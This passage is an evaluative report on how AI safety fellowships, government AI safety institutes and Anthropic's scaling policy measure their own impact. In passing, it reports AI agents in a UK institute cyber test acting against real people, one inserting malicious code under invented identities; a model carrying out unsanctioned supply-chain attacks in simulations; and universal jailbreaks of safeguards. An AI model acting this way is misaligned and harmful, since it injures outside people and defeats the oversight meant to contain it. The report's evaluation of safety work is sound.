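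Answers about concrete alternatives are more informative. When MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done that summer instead, 50% chose independent research, 46% studying on their own and 41% a job at a tech company (they could choose more than one). In answers MATS reported for the following winter, 24% said they might have done alignment research without a mentor, 13% said they might have done it with one, and 21% said they might have worked at a tech company outside alignment. These answers cover only one season of each person's life, but they suggest that many fellows would otherwise have done similar work with less support, so MATS may mostly have affected how fast and how well they progressed. Kidd likewise says MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers sooner.

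Self-reports are also good for finding cases to investigate. A few alumni described harm, including one who came away feeling out of place in the field and became less involved. Others said whole organisations exist because of MATS. The survey can't show how many researchers MATS has added, because respondents can't observe what they would have done without it.

One of those organisations, the safety group Apollo Research, also shows how two programs can count the same success. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo would not exist without it, and AI Safety Camp's organisers list two of Apollo's founders and four of its employees among their alumni. Both programs may deserve credit, since a new organisation can depend on several things at once, but a funder who added up their results would count Apollo twice. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay's analysis of more than 600 alumni of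 nine fellowships, found 13 links between MATS and SPAR, another research program, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. Clay also estimated, from a quick and partly automated reading of people's careers, that 80% of fellowship alumni now work in AI safety. If several programs each claim the same person, adding up their claims would count that person more than once.

### Newer data from MATS

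Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was preparing an updated impact analysis. No finished version has appeared, but some of the data have. An unsigned analysis of a 2025 alumni survey by MATS covers 123 respondents and includes a warning that the sample heavily over-represents engaged and successful alumni. Its employment figures are hard to use because, in the newest cohort, 94% of respondents are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier AI company, which is possible only if the categories overlap almost completely.

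The publication figures are more reliable, because a separate tracker covers fellows whether or not they answer surveys. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) reports the tracker's counts by cohort, which allows a rough check on the survey. All ten survey respondents from cohorts 5.0 and 5.1 said they had published since MATS, but the tracker shows publications for only 33 of 51 fellows (65%). For the next four cohorts, the figures are close, at 74% of respondents and 76% of fellows. The tracker had more time to pick up papers and may define a publication differently, but this evidence suggests that the survey overstates publication rates considerably for some cohorts and hardly at all for others.

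The tracker also shows that comparing cohorts of different ages can be misleading. In cohort 7.1, 37 of 46 fellows had published, compared with 12 of 87 in cohort 9.0, which had had only about six months to do so.

Everyone in the tracker got into MATS, so it can't show what would have happened to them otherwise. MATS does have records that can help estimate this. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that about 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 program, about 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the applicants had applied in an earlier round. Most of them had presumably been turned down, and their careers between applications are the best available evidence of what happens to keen applicants without MATS.

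### What applicants planned beforehand

A program can look at what participants wrote before it began, instead of asking alumni what they would have done without it. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* did this, and it is much more careful than the 25% claim that Thomas-Walters criticised. From the application forms, BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 people it admitted were already working on AI safety. Its staff later searched online for all 342 and found 123 working on it more or less full time, an increase of 105.

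BlueDot then grouped the 105 people by their original plans. In their applications, 85 had said they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claims only that the course helped them enter the field sooner or do more once they were in it. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot thinks most of them would be doing something else if they hadn't taken the course.

The course cost roughly £440 a student, or about £150,000 in all, which is around £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20. The second figure is more believable, but it also credits the course with everything that happened to those 20 people afterwards. Interest in AI grew enormously after 2022, and some people who had never considered a safety career would have moved into one without any course. BlueDot could have estimated how many by looking up the applicants it rejected, of whom there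 were about a hundred (it had 450 applications for 342 places).

All of these studies also cover only the people who enter the field. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs had published anything on whether employers would otherwise have hired someone equally good for the same jobs. This question may matter more each year. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the job market the audit cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026 alone, but says the field lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If she is right, many placements of junior researchers only change which of several good candidates gets the job.

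### Models that look like results

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) goes further than any of these studies by estimating the value of the research participants go on to do. The center, a research and field-building nonprofit, measures this value in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by an average research scientist at peak productivity on a topic of standard relevance. The model multiplies a participant's hours, type of job, ability, choice of topic and several other factors, sums the result over a 60-year career, and subtracts the corresponding total without the program.

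The estimates are very precise, though nobody observed the effects. A $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, is estimated to produce 150 research years, compared with 84 from spending $500,000 on a talented scientist. The estimate for the social is higher because, in the model, guests shift their research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards, including some who stayed only a little over five minutes. The center's staff estimated the size of that shift by asking practitioners what they believed and then adjusting the answers to make them consistent.

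The center calls the assumptions behind its figures "first-pass guesses" and models the programs as if they had not yet taken place. It recommends that future studies compare participants' research records from before and after the programs with those of a control group. Until someone makes that comparison, the figures are still forecasts, even though the programs are over.

Small changes to such a model can greatly change its estimate. When a commenter asked how AI Safety Camp would compare, Holton assumed that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would do ten good years of research, which gives 333 research years per million dollars. He then discounted later years by 20% a year, as the center does, and excluded the half of the alumni he guessed would become engineers, which lowered the estimate to about 75. He added that a three-year delay before people start work would halve it again.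 Together, these changes reduced the estimate by almost 90% without any new information about the people who attended the camp.

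## What government AI safety institutes report about themselves

A government institute that tests AI models should have a record of each weakness it reported to a developer and what the developer did next, which would help it judge its past work. No such public record turned up for the UK's institute, the first of these bodies, although it has published a good deal about how many models it tests and how it tests them.

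The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It tests advanced models, often before release, for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also publishes research, builds testing software and briefs officials. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year.

### Two annual reviews

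AISI has reviewed its own work twice. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, covers the period to November 2024. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by a later director, lists ten achievements.

| Claim | First-year review | 2025 review | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 16 | More than 30 in total | Output |
| Tools released | Inspect, with dozens of ready-made tests | Three more, including ControlArena | Output |
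| Weaknesses found | No figure | Dozens, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Output |
| Tools adopted by others | Other governments, some leading developers | Governments, companies, academics | Outcome |
| Safeguards changed | No claim | "Concrete mitigations", no figure | Outcome |
| Release decisions changed | No claim | No claim | Outcome |
| Difference the testing made | No estimate | No estimate | Impact |

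The claims about tools are easy to check, since anyone can download Inspect, the AI Security Institute's software for running model tests. The claims about models are harder to check because neither review lists the models, though both name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as partners. By the end of 2025, the headlines and summaries on the institute's blog had named only five tested models: OpenAI's o1 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. They named several more in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

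Large vulnerability counts need careful reading because they depend partly on how many attempts the testers make. Beaumont mentions an exercise with the security company Grey Swan that found 62,000 vulnerabilities. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* describes what appears to be the same exercise as 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models, or about one success in 29 attempts. With twice as many attempts, the testers would presumably have found many more vulnerabilities in the same models.

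The first review also contained expectations that Beaumont could have checked in the second. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI was working with industry and other governments on specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that the government planned to give the institute a statutory footing, which they called critical to its power and independence. Neither is among Beaumont's ten achievements, though the statutory footing was not up to AISI, since only Parliament can pass a law. Ilott and Leung had also hoped to test for new threats and work with more companies, and Beaumont reports progress on both, with tests for self-replication and an agreement involving the developer Cohere. But readers have to compare the two documents themselves to learn this.

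### From a weakness to a fix

Beaumont's most important claim is that AISI helped developers fix flaws. He writes that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request. He doesn't say how many of the vulnerabilities the companies fixed.

Ministers have been more definite. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. This is a claim about an outcome, and the two companies could confirm or deny it. But Narayan gave no model, flaw or date, so nobody outside could check a particular case. A September 2025 AISI blog post about its voluntary work with both companies on model security is the obvious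 place to start looking for cases.

Even if the companies fixed every flaw AISI reported, the effect of its testing would depend on how many of those flaws the companies' own testers or contractors would have found before anyone exploited them. A developer could estimate this reasonably well by checking which of the flaws were already in its internal records when AISI reported them. AISI can't make this estimate alone because it doesn't see those records.

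Fixing flaws one at a time may also do less for safety than the totals suggest. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, found vulnerabilities in every system tested. It also found that one model's safeguards took 40 times as much effort to break as another's. AISI may have helped strengthen safeguards, but developers also had other reasons to improve them, such as avoiding bad publicity and following their own safety policies. A comparison of two models can't separate these causes.

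There is even less evidence about release decisions. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's work "strengthens safeguards in real systems" and helps companies with decisions about deployment. Neither annual review gives an example of a company that delayed, restricted or cancelled a release because of an AISI test. Such cases may exist but go unreported, because a company that held a model back for two weeks would have little reason to announce it, and AISI might not be free to.

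AISI's tests are also supposed to inform the government, and ministers are evidently using the results when they report to Parliament. In a September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. To show that the results also affected government decisions, someone would have to identify a decision that the government would have made differently, or later, without them.

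### What confidentiality hides

Pre-release testing depends on trust. A developer gives AISI access to an unreleased model, sometimes with safety filters switched off so that testers can see what it can do. AISI reports what it finds, and the developer decides what to do. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and that it never endorses a model as safe.

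Some of this secrecy is justified. A working method for getting past a safeguard would help attackers, and details of an unreleased model would help competitors. Neither reason applies strongly to totals. AISI could publish how many serious flaws it reported in a year, and how many were fixed before release, without telling an attacker anything useful. With so few developers involved, though, readers might guess which company a bad number belonged to, and the companies could object.

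Their objections matter because AISI has no legal power to demand access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), a commentary on the institute's future, describes how fragile that access is. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. An institute that can lose access this way has an incentive to avoid embarrassing its partners.

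(Those 17 days could be useful to an evaluator. If a company released a model during them, its safeguards could be compared with those of models that AISI had seen first. It would be a comparison of British testing with American testing, though, and a model or two wouldn't settle much.)

AISI has published unwelcome findings about models despite depending on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Outsiders seldom learn how the developer responds to such findings.

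The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published an unflattering account of its own work. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers a cyber test in July 2026 in which AI agents with open internet access acted against real people and organisations. AISI's staff found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to get it approved, but the human maintainer refused.

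AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also said that some tasks were misconfigured, so agents wrongly believed they could not succeed within the rules, and that it had no monitoring to watch the test as it ran. AISI promised tighter controls and an audit of past tests, and said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that also tests models, review the incident independently.

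This account comes closer to an ex-post evaluation than either annual review. It concerns one named action, compares the result with what staff had expected, and reports a failure. The failure would have been hard to keep quiet because the agents had left traces on a public website, but AISI gave much more detail than it had to. However, the account addresses whether the test was safe to run, and even a perfectly contained test might not lead to any change in the model.

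### Checks from outside

One outside review was under way by late 2025. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), a contract notice from AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, records a payment of £63,542.92 to SaferAI, a French organisation, to review AISI's risk assessment methods. The department awarded the contract without competition on the grounds that, for technical reasons, no one else could do the work. The price is about a thousandth of AISI's annual funding. A search found no published report from the review, and no evaluation by anyone else of the effect of AISI's testing. Even if SaferAI's report appears, it would examine how AISI assesses risks, much as Giving What We Can's reviews examine how funders choose grants.

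The National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, could examine AISI more closely because it has access to departments' internal records. However, no NAO study of AISI was found. The NAO's overview of the whole department, *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025), mentions AISI only in passing, and none of the three forthcoming studies it lists is about the institute.

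Committees of MPs have paid closer attention, mostly to AISI's powers. Their most pointed finding came early, from comparing results with a stated expectation. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that some developers had not given AISI access to their models before release, although companies had agreed to this at the November 2023 summit. The committee asked the next government to name those developers. Ilott and Leung's review, written some months later, names three companies that cooperated and none that refused.

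The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) called AISI's work "invaluable". Its summary lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of legal power to see models and of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The list doesn't include a lack of evidence about what AISI's own tests achieve. The summary does warn that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety, which makes it more important to know how often they have disagreed and who gave way.

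The committee heard from witnesses who were well placed to answer that question. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence in the same session as AISI when the inquiry opened in October 2026 (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The transcript may contain specific cases.

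Written questions have produced less. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked what assessment the department had made of whether current risk modelling for advanced AI was adequate. The written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described AISI's purpose and cited no assessment, though one may exist.

Praise from commentators is not always independent evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective" and list real achievements, but their supporting links all lead to official pages, including AISI's blog. It is unclear whether independent researchers, such as those at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, have measured the effect of AISI's testing.

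### Whether official evaluation duties apply

The Treasury's *Magenta Book* recommends a substantial study of costly, uncertain programs such as AISI. But the book is guidance, and leaving a program unevaluated is not illegal.

AISI has a weak case for exemption from these expectations on the grounds of size. The NAO has found that some government requirements suit small organisations badly, but AISI has more than 100 technical staff and is part of DSIT, not a separate organisation. Another contract notice, DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, describes it as a directorate within the department. The department's evaluation strategy therefore ought to cover it. DSIT (2025) published that strategy, its first, in February 2025. The strategy aims to improve the governance of evaluation, ensure sound methods, and widen the publication and use of results.

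AISI's work is also harder to pick out in DSIT's figures because the institute is a directorate of that much larger department. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) allots AISI £240 million from a research budget that covers the four years to 2029–30. The department places AISI under an outcome called "technology you can trust", and measures that outcome by a single indicator, the share of adults who report meeting potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That share fell from 68% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, and it would probably not change if AISI doubled its work or shut down. The department's delivery plan for 2025–26 may contain a more relevant measure, but officials agreed the plan internally and did not publish it.

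The same annual report shows that the department can measure results when it wants to. The department reports reaching 95% geographic coverage for 4G mobile signal a year before its December 2025 target. It also reports that an AI tool for analysing public consultations saved 2,418 hours of staff time. Safer AI is much harder to measure than mobile coverage, but fixed vulnerabilities can be counted.

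The UK Space Agency is a fairer comparison because it is also technical and is now part of the department. In 2024 the NAO found that the agency's arrangements for monitoring and evaluation were insufficient. The agency has since published its own evaluation strategy, which officials updated in June 2026 after the merger. No equivalent for AISI turned up. It is also uncertain which department's strategy will apply in future, since by September 2026 the minister for AI belonged to both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office's evaluation strategy for 2026–2030 supports adaptive methods for fast-moving policy areas, so official policy does not exempt those areas from evaluation because of their speed.

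### The US, the EU and the international network

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release in 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. These are evaluations of models rather than of CAISI itself. It is not established whether GAO or the department's inspector general has examined what CAISI's work changed.

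American law is stricter than British guidance. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act) requires large federal agencies to appoint an evaluation officer and publish an evaluation plan every year. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, so the duty falls on the department, which decides which studies are significant enough to include. The department may choose to evaluate CAISI, but it could leave CAISI out of every plan and still comply with the Act.

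The EU's AI Office is the only one of the three whose founding rules set a date for reviewing it. The office is part of the European Commission and oversees the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate how the office is functioning by 2 August 2028, including whether it has enough powers and resources, and to report to the European Parliament and the Council. The fixed date and the duty to publish are valuable because officials can't quietly drop the study. But the Commission will be evaluating part of itself, and it could assess the office's powers and resources without estimating whether the office has made any model safer.

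The institutes also work together in a network that first met in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 AISI described a joint exercise in which members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Posts in February and July 2026 set out where members agree on how to test models and which questions remain open. Testing methods are a sensible place for a young network to begin, since institutes that measure differently can't compare results. An evaluator could also use these posts to check whether members' later tests follow the practices they agreed on.

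## What AI companies have said about their own safety policies

AI companies are better placed than anyone else to evaluate their own safety policies, because they know which releases they delayed, which flaws they fixed and what their staff planned to do regardless of the policy. The clearest published example of such an evaluation comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February 2026 it assessed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had followed since September 2023 on what safeguards a new model needs. It published a thorough rewrite of the policy the same day.

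### Four hopes and four verdicts

Anthropic's old policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reached a specified level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the company would apply stricter safeguards. It defined one set of safeguards, ASL-3, in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined. It also said it would pause training or release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

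When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version of its policy, it described the four parts of the old version's theory of change and said how each had turned out.

| What Anthropic hoped | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy would push its own staff to build safeguards | Success | Filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons; ASL-3 in force since May 2025 |
| Rivals would adopt similar policies, and laws might follow | Success | Frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind; laws in California, New York and the EU |
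| Reaching a threshold would help persuade others that the risk was real | Mostly a disappointment | Tests couldn't settle whether models had crossed the thresholds |
| Governments would help with safeguards too hard for one company | Disappointment | Slow government action and a turn towards competitiveness |

The third hope failed because it was much harder than Anthropic had expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models became good enough at biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon, and a slow laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave rivals and governments little reason to do the same.

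The fourth hope mattered because the higher levels would require strict protection against model theft. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers the strictest standard "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies.

By the four tests set out earlier, this is a serious attempt at an ex-post evaluation, but it has almost no counterfactual. It evaluates a named policy, though it treats four versions as one. It compares results with expectations, but Anthropic wrote this list of expectations in 2026, after it knew the results. Older documents support parts of the list. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says the company wanted to show that such policies could work as standards, and hoped that good regulation would eventually replace voluntary commitments. Neither document contains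 a forecast that could clearly be proved wrong, such as how many rivals would follow and by when.

The claim that Anthropic influenced its rivals rests mostly on timing. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since. But governments were also asking for such policies. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Anthropic probably did influence the others, since they could copy its text. To find out how much, someone would have to ask the people who wrote the rival frameworks when they started and what they were working from.

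Anthropic could test the claim about its own staff much more easily. It could look for launches it delayed until the safeguards were ready, and for engineers whom managers moved onto safeguards because of the policy. The 2024 reflections contain some evidence of this sort. About 8% of employees were working on security or related work, and the security team was using the policy's targets to set priorities. But Anthropic expected that share to grow as its models became more valuable to thieves, and the threat of theft would have been a reason to spend on security under any policy.

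The fourth test is whether outsiders would have learned of a bad result. Anthropic did publish two disappointments, but it was judging itself, and it decided to publish after it knew what its assessment would say. The disappointments were also its reasons for loosening a commitment. A company that wanted to loosen the commitment for commercial reasons could have written much the same assessment, so readers need evidence from outside the company to tell whether the motive was commercial.

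Six months later, one of the successes turned out to be less complete than Anthropic had thought. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that the ASL-3 filters had never run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, including when Anthropic assessed the policy in February. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody would have noticed misuse at the time.

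Anthropic then used a model to search the old transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did no harm, but it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. This is a good example of a company evaluating its past work, because Anthropic checked an earlier judgement against new evidence and published a less favourable one.

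### Looser rules after each review

Anthropic's largest change in February was dropping its promise to pause. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. The new policy divides the old commitments into steps Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't necessarily follow alone.

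Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy change at first but came to accept it, because they would rather a company state honestly what it will do than make a promise it won't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that the company would ever really pause, and a footnote in the old policy allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

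They also report a reason for the change that Anthropic left out of the list of disappointments in its announcement. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This is arguably the worst fault anyone has found in the policy, because it could distort the judgements that the rest of the policy depended on. An evaluation could look for signs of this, for example by checking whether staff changed the threshold or reinterpreted results when a model came close to it.

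This record doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept its promise, because the company rewrote the policy before its models reached the levels that would have required the hardest safeguards.

Anthropic had looked back twice before. The reflections of May 2024 were mostly about putting the policy into practice, including which tests worked and how hard it was to write precise rules for future models. They already warned that thresholds fixed in advance might be crude or arbitrary. In October 2024 the company checked whether it had kept to the policy, and its update log (Anthropic, 2026) lists four lapses:

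- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy to match.
- It left out some basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, so those tests may have understated what the models could do.
- It had no proper way to show the safety margin that the policy required in one area.

In its October review, Anthropic judged that all four compliance issues posed minimal risk. It changed or clarified the policy in response to three of them, and changed what its staff did in response to only one. After missing a three-month deadline by three days, it extended the deadline to six months. It said that rushing makes tests worse, which is plausible. But a company that relaxes a rule after finding that it broke it is more likely to look compliant at its next self-review, and the October review can't show whether the three-month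 deadline was better.

### The dispute over if-then commitments

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, concludes from the February rewrite that the AI safety field's main plan failed. He says that about three years earlier, people in the field had to choose between asking governments to start slowing AI down at once and asking companies and governments to promise to slow down later if tests showed danger. He guesses that about 60% of the field's talent and funding moved to plans of the second kind. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research would develop the tests, and people inside companies and governments would arrange the promises. In his view, nobody has tests clear enough to trigger anything, and the few organisations that made such promises came to regret them.

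Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, led the work on Anthropic's new policy. He agrees that some of the original hopes now look untenable, but he blames a lack of political will to slow AI down for any reason. An immediate pause would have needed even more political will, so he thinks the episode is stronger evidence against campaigning for one. He also thinks a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point the old policy implied, because researchers would have lost years of useful alignment work and the world would have avoided almost no catastrophic risk.

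Habryka replied that he had never proposed a sudden pause in 2023. He meant measures that slow development from the day they take effect, such as making developers liable for harm or stopping the construction of data centres. The two men are therefore partly arguing about different proposals. Both also have a stake in the dispute, since Habryka argued for direct regulation at the time and Karnofsky helped write the policy he is defending.

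Part of the dispute is about how many people from AI safety worked on tests and commitments. Karnofsky says most worked on neither, and that tests have many other uses. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said only two or three of its current staff had worked full time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another participant in the discussion named more than a dozen with earlier ties to the field. Both could be right, since a summer fellowship or a grantmaking job is a tie to the field but isn't full-time technical work. Someone could settle this reasonably well by defining the terms and then going through grants and career histories from 2023 to 2025.

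It is harder to know what the same people would have achieved by lobbying for direct limits. The legislative record should help, but the two sides would have to agree on how to read it. Anthropic lists the EU's code of practice among the rules its policy helped to inspire. Habryka sees the EU's AI Act, which the code puts into practice, as closer to the direct regulation he favours. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some harms, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, so Habryka can cite the votes and Karnofsky can cite the veto. A fairer test would have someone who doesn't know the outcomes sort many bills into conditional and direct ones, and then compare how far each kind got for a similar amount of lobbying.

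One commitment did work roughly as written. When Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models had reached the biological threshold, it applied ASL-3 and found the burden reasonable. This is evidence that if-then commitments can achieve something, though this one was fairly easy to keep.

The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If the obstacle was a lack of political will, if-then commitments should become popular again as governments grow more worried about AI. If the obstacle was the thresholds, growing worry should lead to limits that don't depend on them. It is too early to tell which is happening. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers withholding it if they see signs of trouble, whether by choice or because a rule requires it. Such a rule would still be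 conditional, and someone would have to decide what counts as a sign of trouble.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public so that its safety measures can keep up. The company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so it evidently didn't need the promise. But years under the old policy may have made its staff more willing to accept a pause, and only people inside the company could say whether that happened.

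### Grading the safety roadmap

Anthropic has replaced some of its old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that it can miss without breaking its safety policy. It promised to grade its progress in public. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the goals it has finished or changed, keeps their original wording and target dates and, in most cases, the company's stated confidence. Five of the goals set in February 2026 were no longer on the roadmap by December.

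| Goal | Target | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on retaining customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Not stated | Marked complete 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Moderate to high | Retired 19 October, partly unmet |
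| Automate the search for ways past the weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished 6 October |

This is a better record of expectations than most AI safety institutions have published, and it makes quiet revisions harder. When Anthropic moved a deadline for one of the security projects from 15 May to 30 September, it said so ten days before the original date and explained why. But Anthropic grades itself very leniently. It described that project as broadly achieved although it had done little on the physical security controls in the plan. It retired the goal about the constitution after admitting that it had tested its arguments less thoroughly than intended. It has not labeled any goal "missed". Phrases such as "moderate confidence" also can't be scored the way Open Philanthropy scored its staff's percentages.

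Most of the goals concern outputs, such as a report or a prototype, so Anthropic could meet all of them without making its models safer. Two entries contain something closer to evidence of an effect. For the weapons filters, Anthropic compared its automated attacks with the best submissions from outsiders who had competed for rewards. Across eight test questions and three generations of filters, the automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied one. It took a day or two, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself but had written down the standard eight months earlier.

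The other entry is less impressive but may be more useful. Anthropic had begun checking samples of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. The checks found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, so it stopped doing them routinely. This amounts to a small estimate of what would be missed without the checks. The estimate would be stronger if staff had planted some known conflicts in the data, because the checks may have missed conflicts that were there.

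Anthropic has also started an annual Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026), in which it judges its progress towards its charter. The report ends with comments from the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. In the foreword, Anthropic promises an honest accounting and then lists achievements, such as more than 33,000 serious security flaws found with Claude's help.

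### Outside reviews and later versions

The new policy also requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only when a model is extremely capable and the public version leaves out a good deal. Williams and Freund complained that the company would mostly be evaluating itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to ask for an outside review, but the Trust had not used it by August.

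Some outside reviews have happened anyway. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the February report's claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the survey would have looked just as reassuring.

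Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to show that the risk was very low, though it agreed with that conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of such automation. An outsider who had checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the problem with the evidence.

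The terms of these reviews have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review in May and the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on the company's own report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared much more internal data and could remove only non-public information. METR was free to say whether Anthropic had removed any. This time METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

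Five days later, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, the company had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though the company wasn't certain. Both statements can be true, but they show how much room for judgement the thresholds still leave.

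Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, had criticised Anthropic's new policy because the company can change it at any time, which in his view makes everything depend on trust (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). After the August report, he wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of risk reports, since the company had disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet (*Anthropic Risk Report*). He made this conditional on Anthropic not leaving out the worst. Anthropic had a Claude model check part of the draft against internal records, and the model's review concluded that the company could have published an outline of an incident it had removed entirely. Anthropic published that criticism but still left the incident out.

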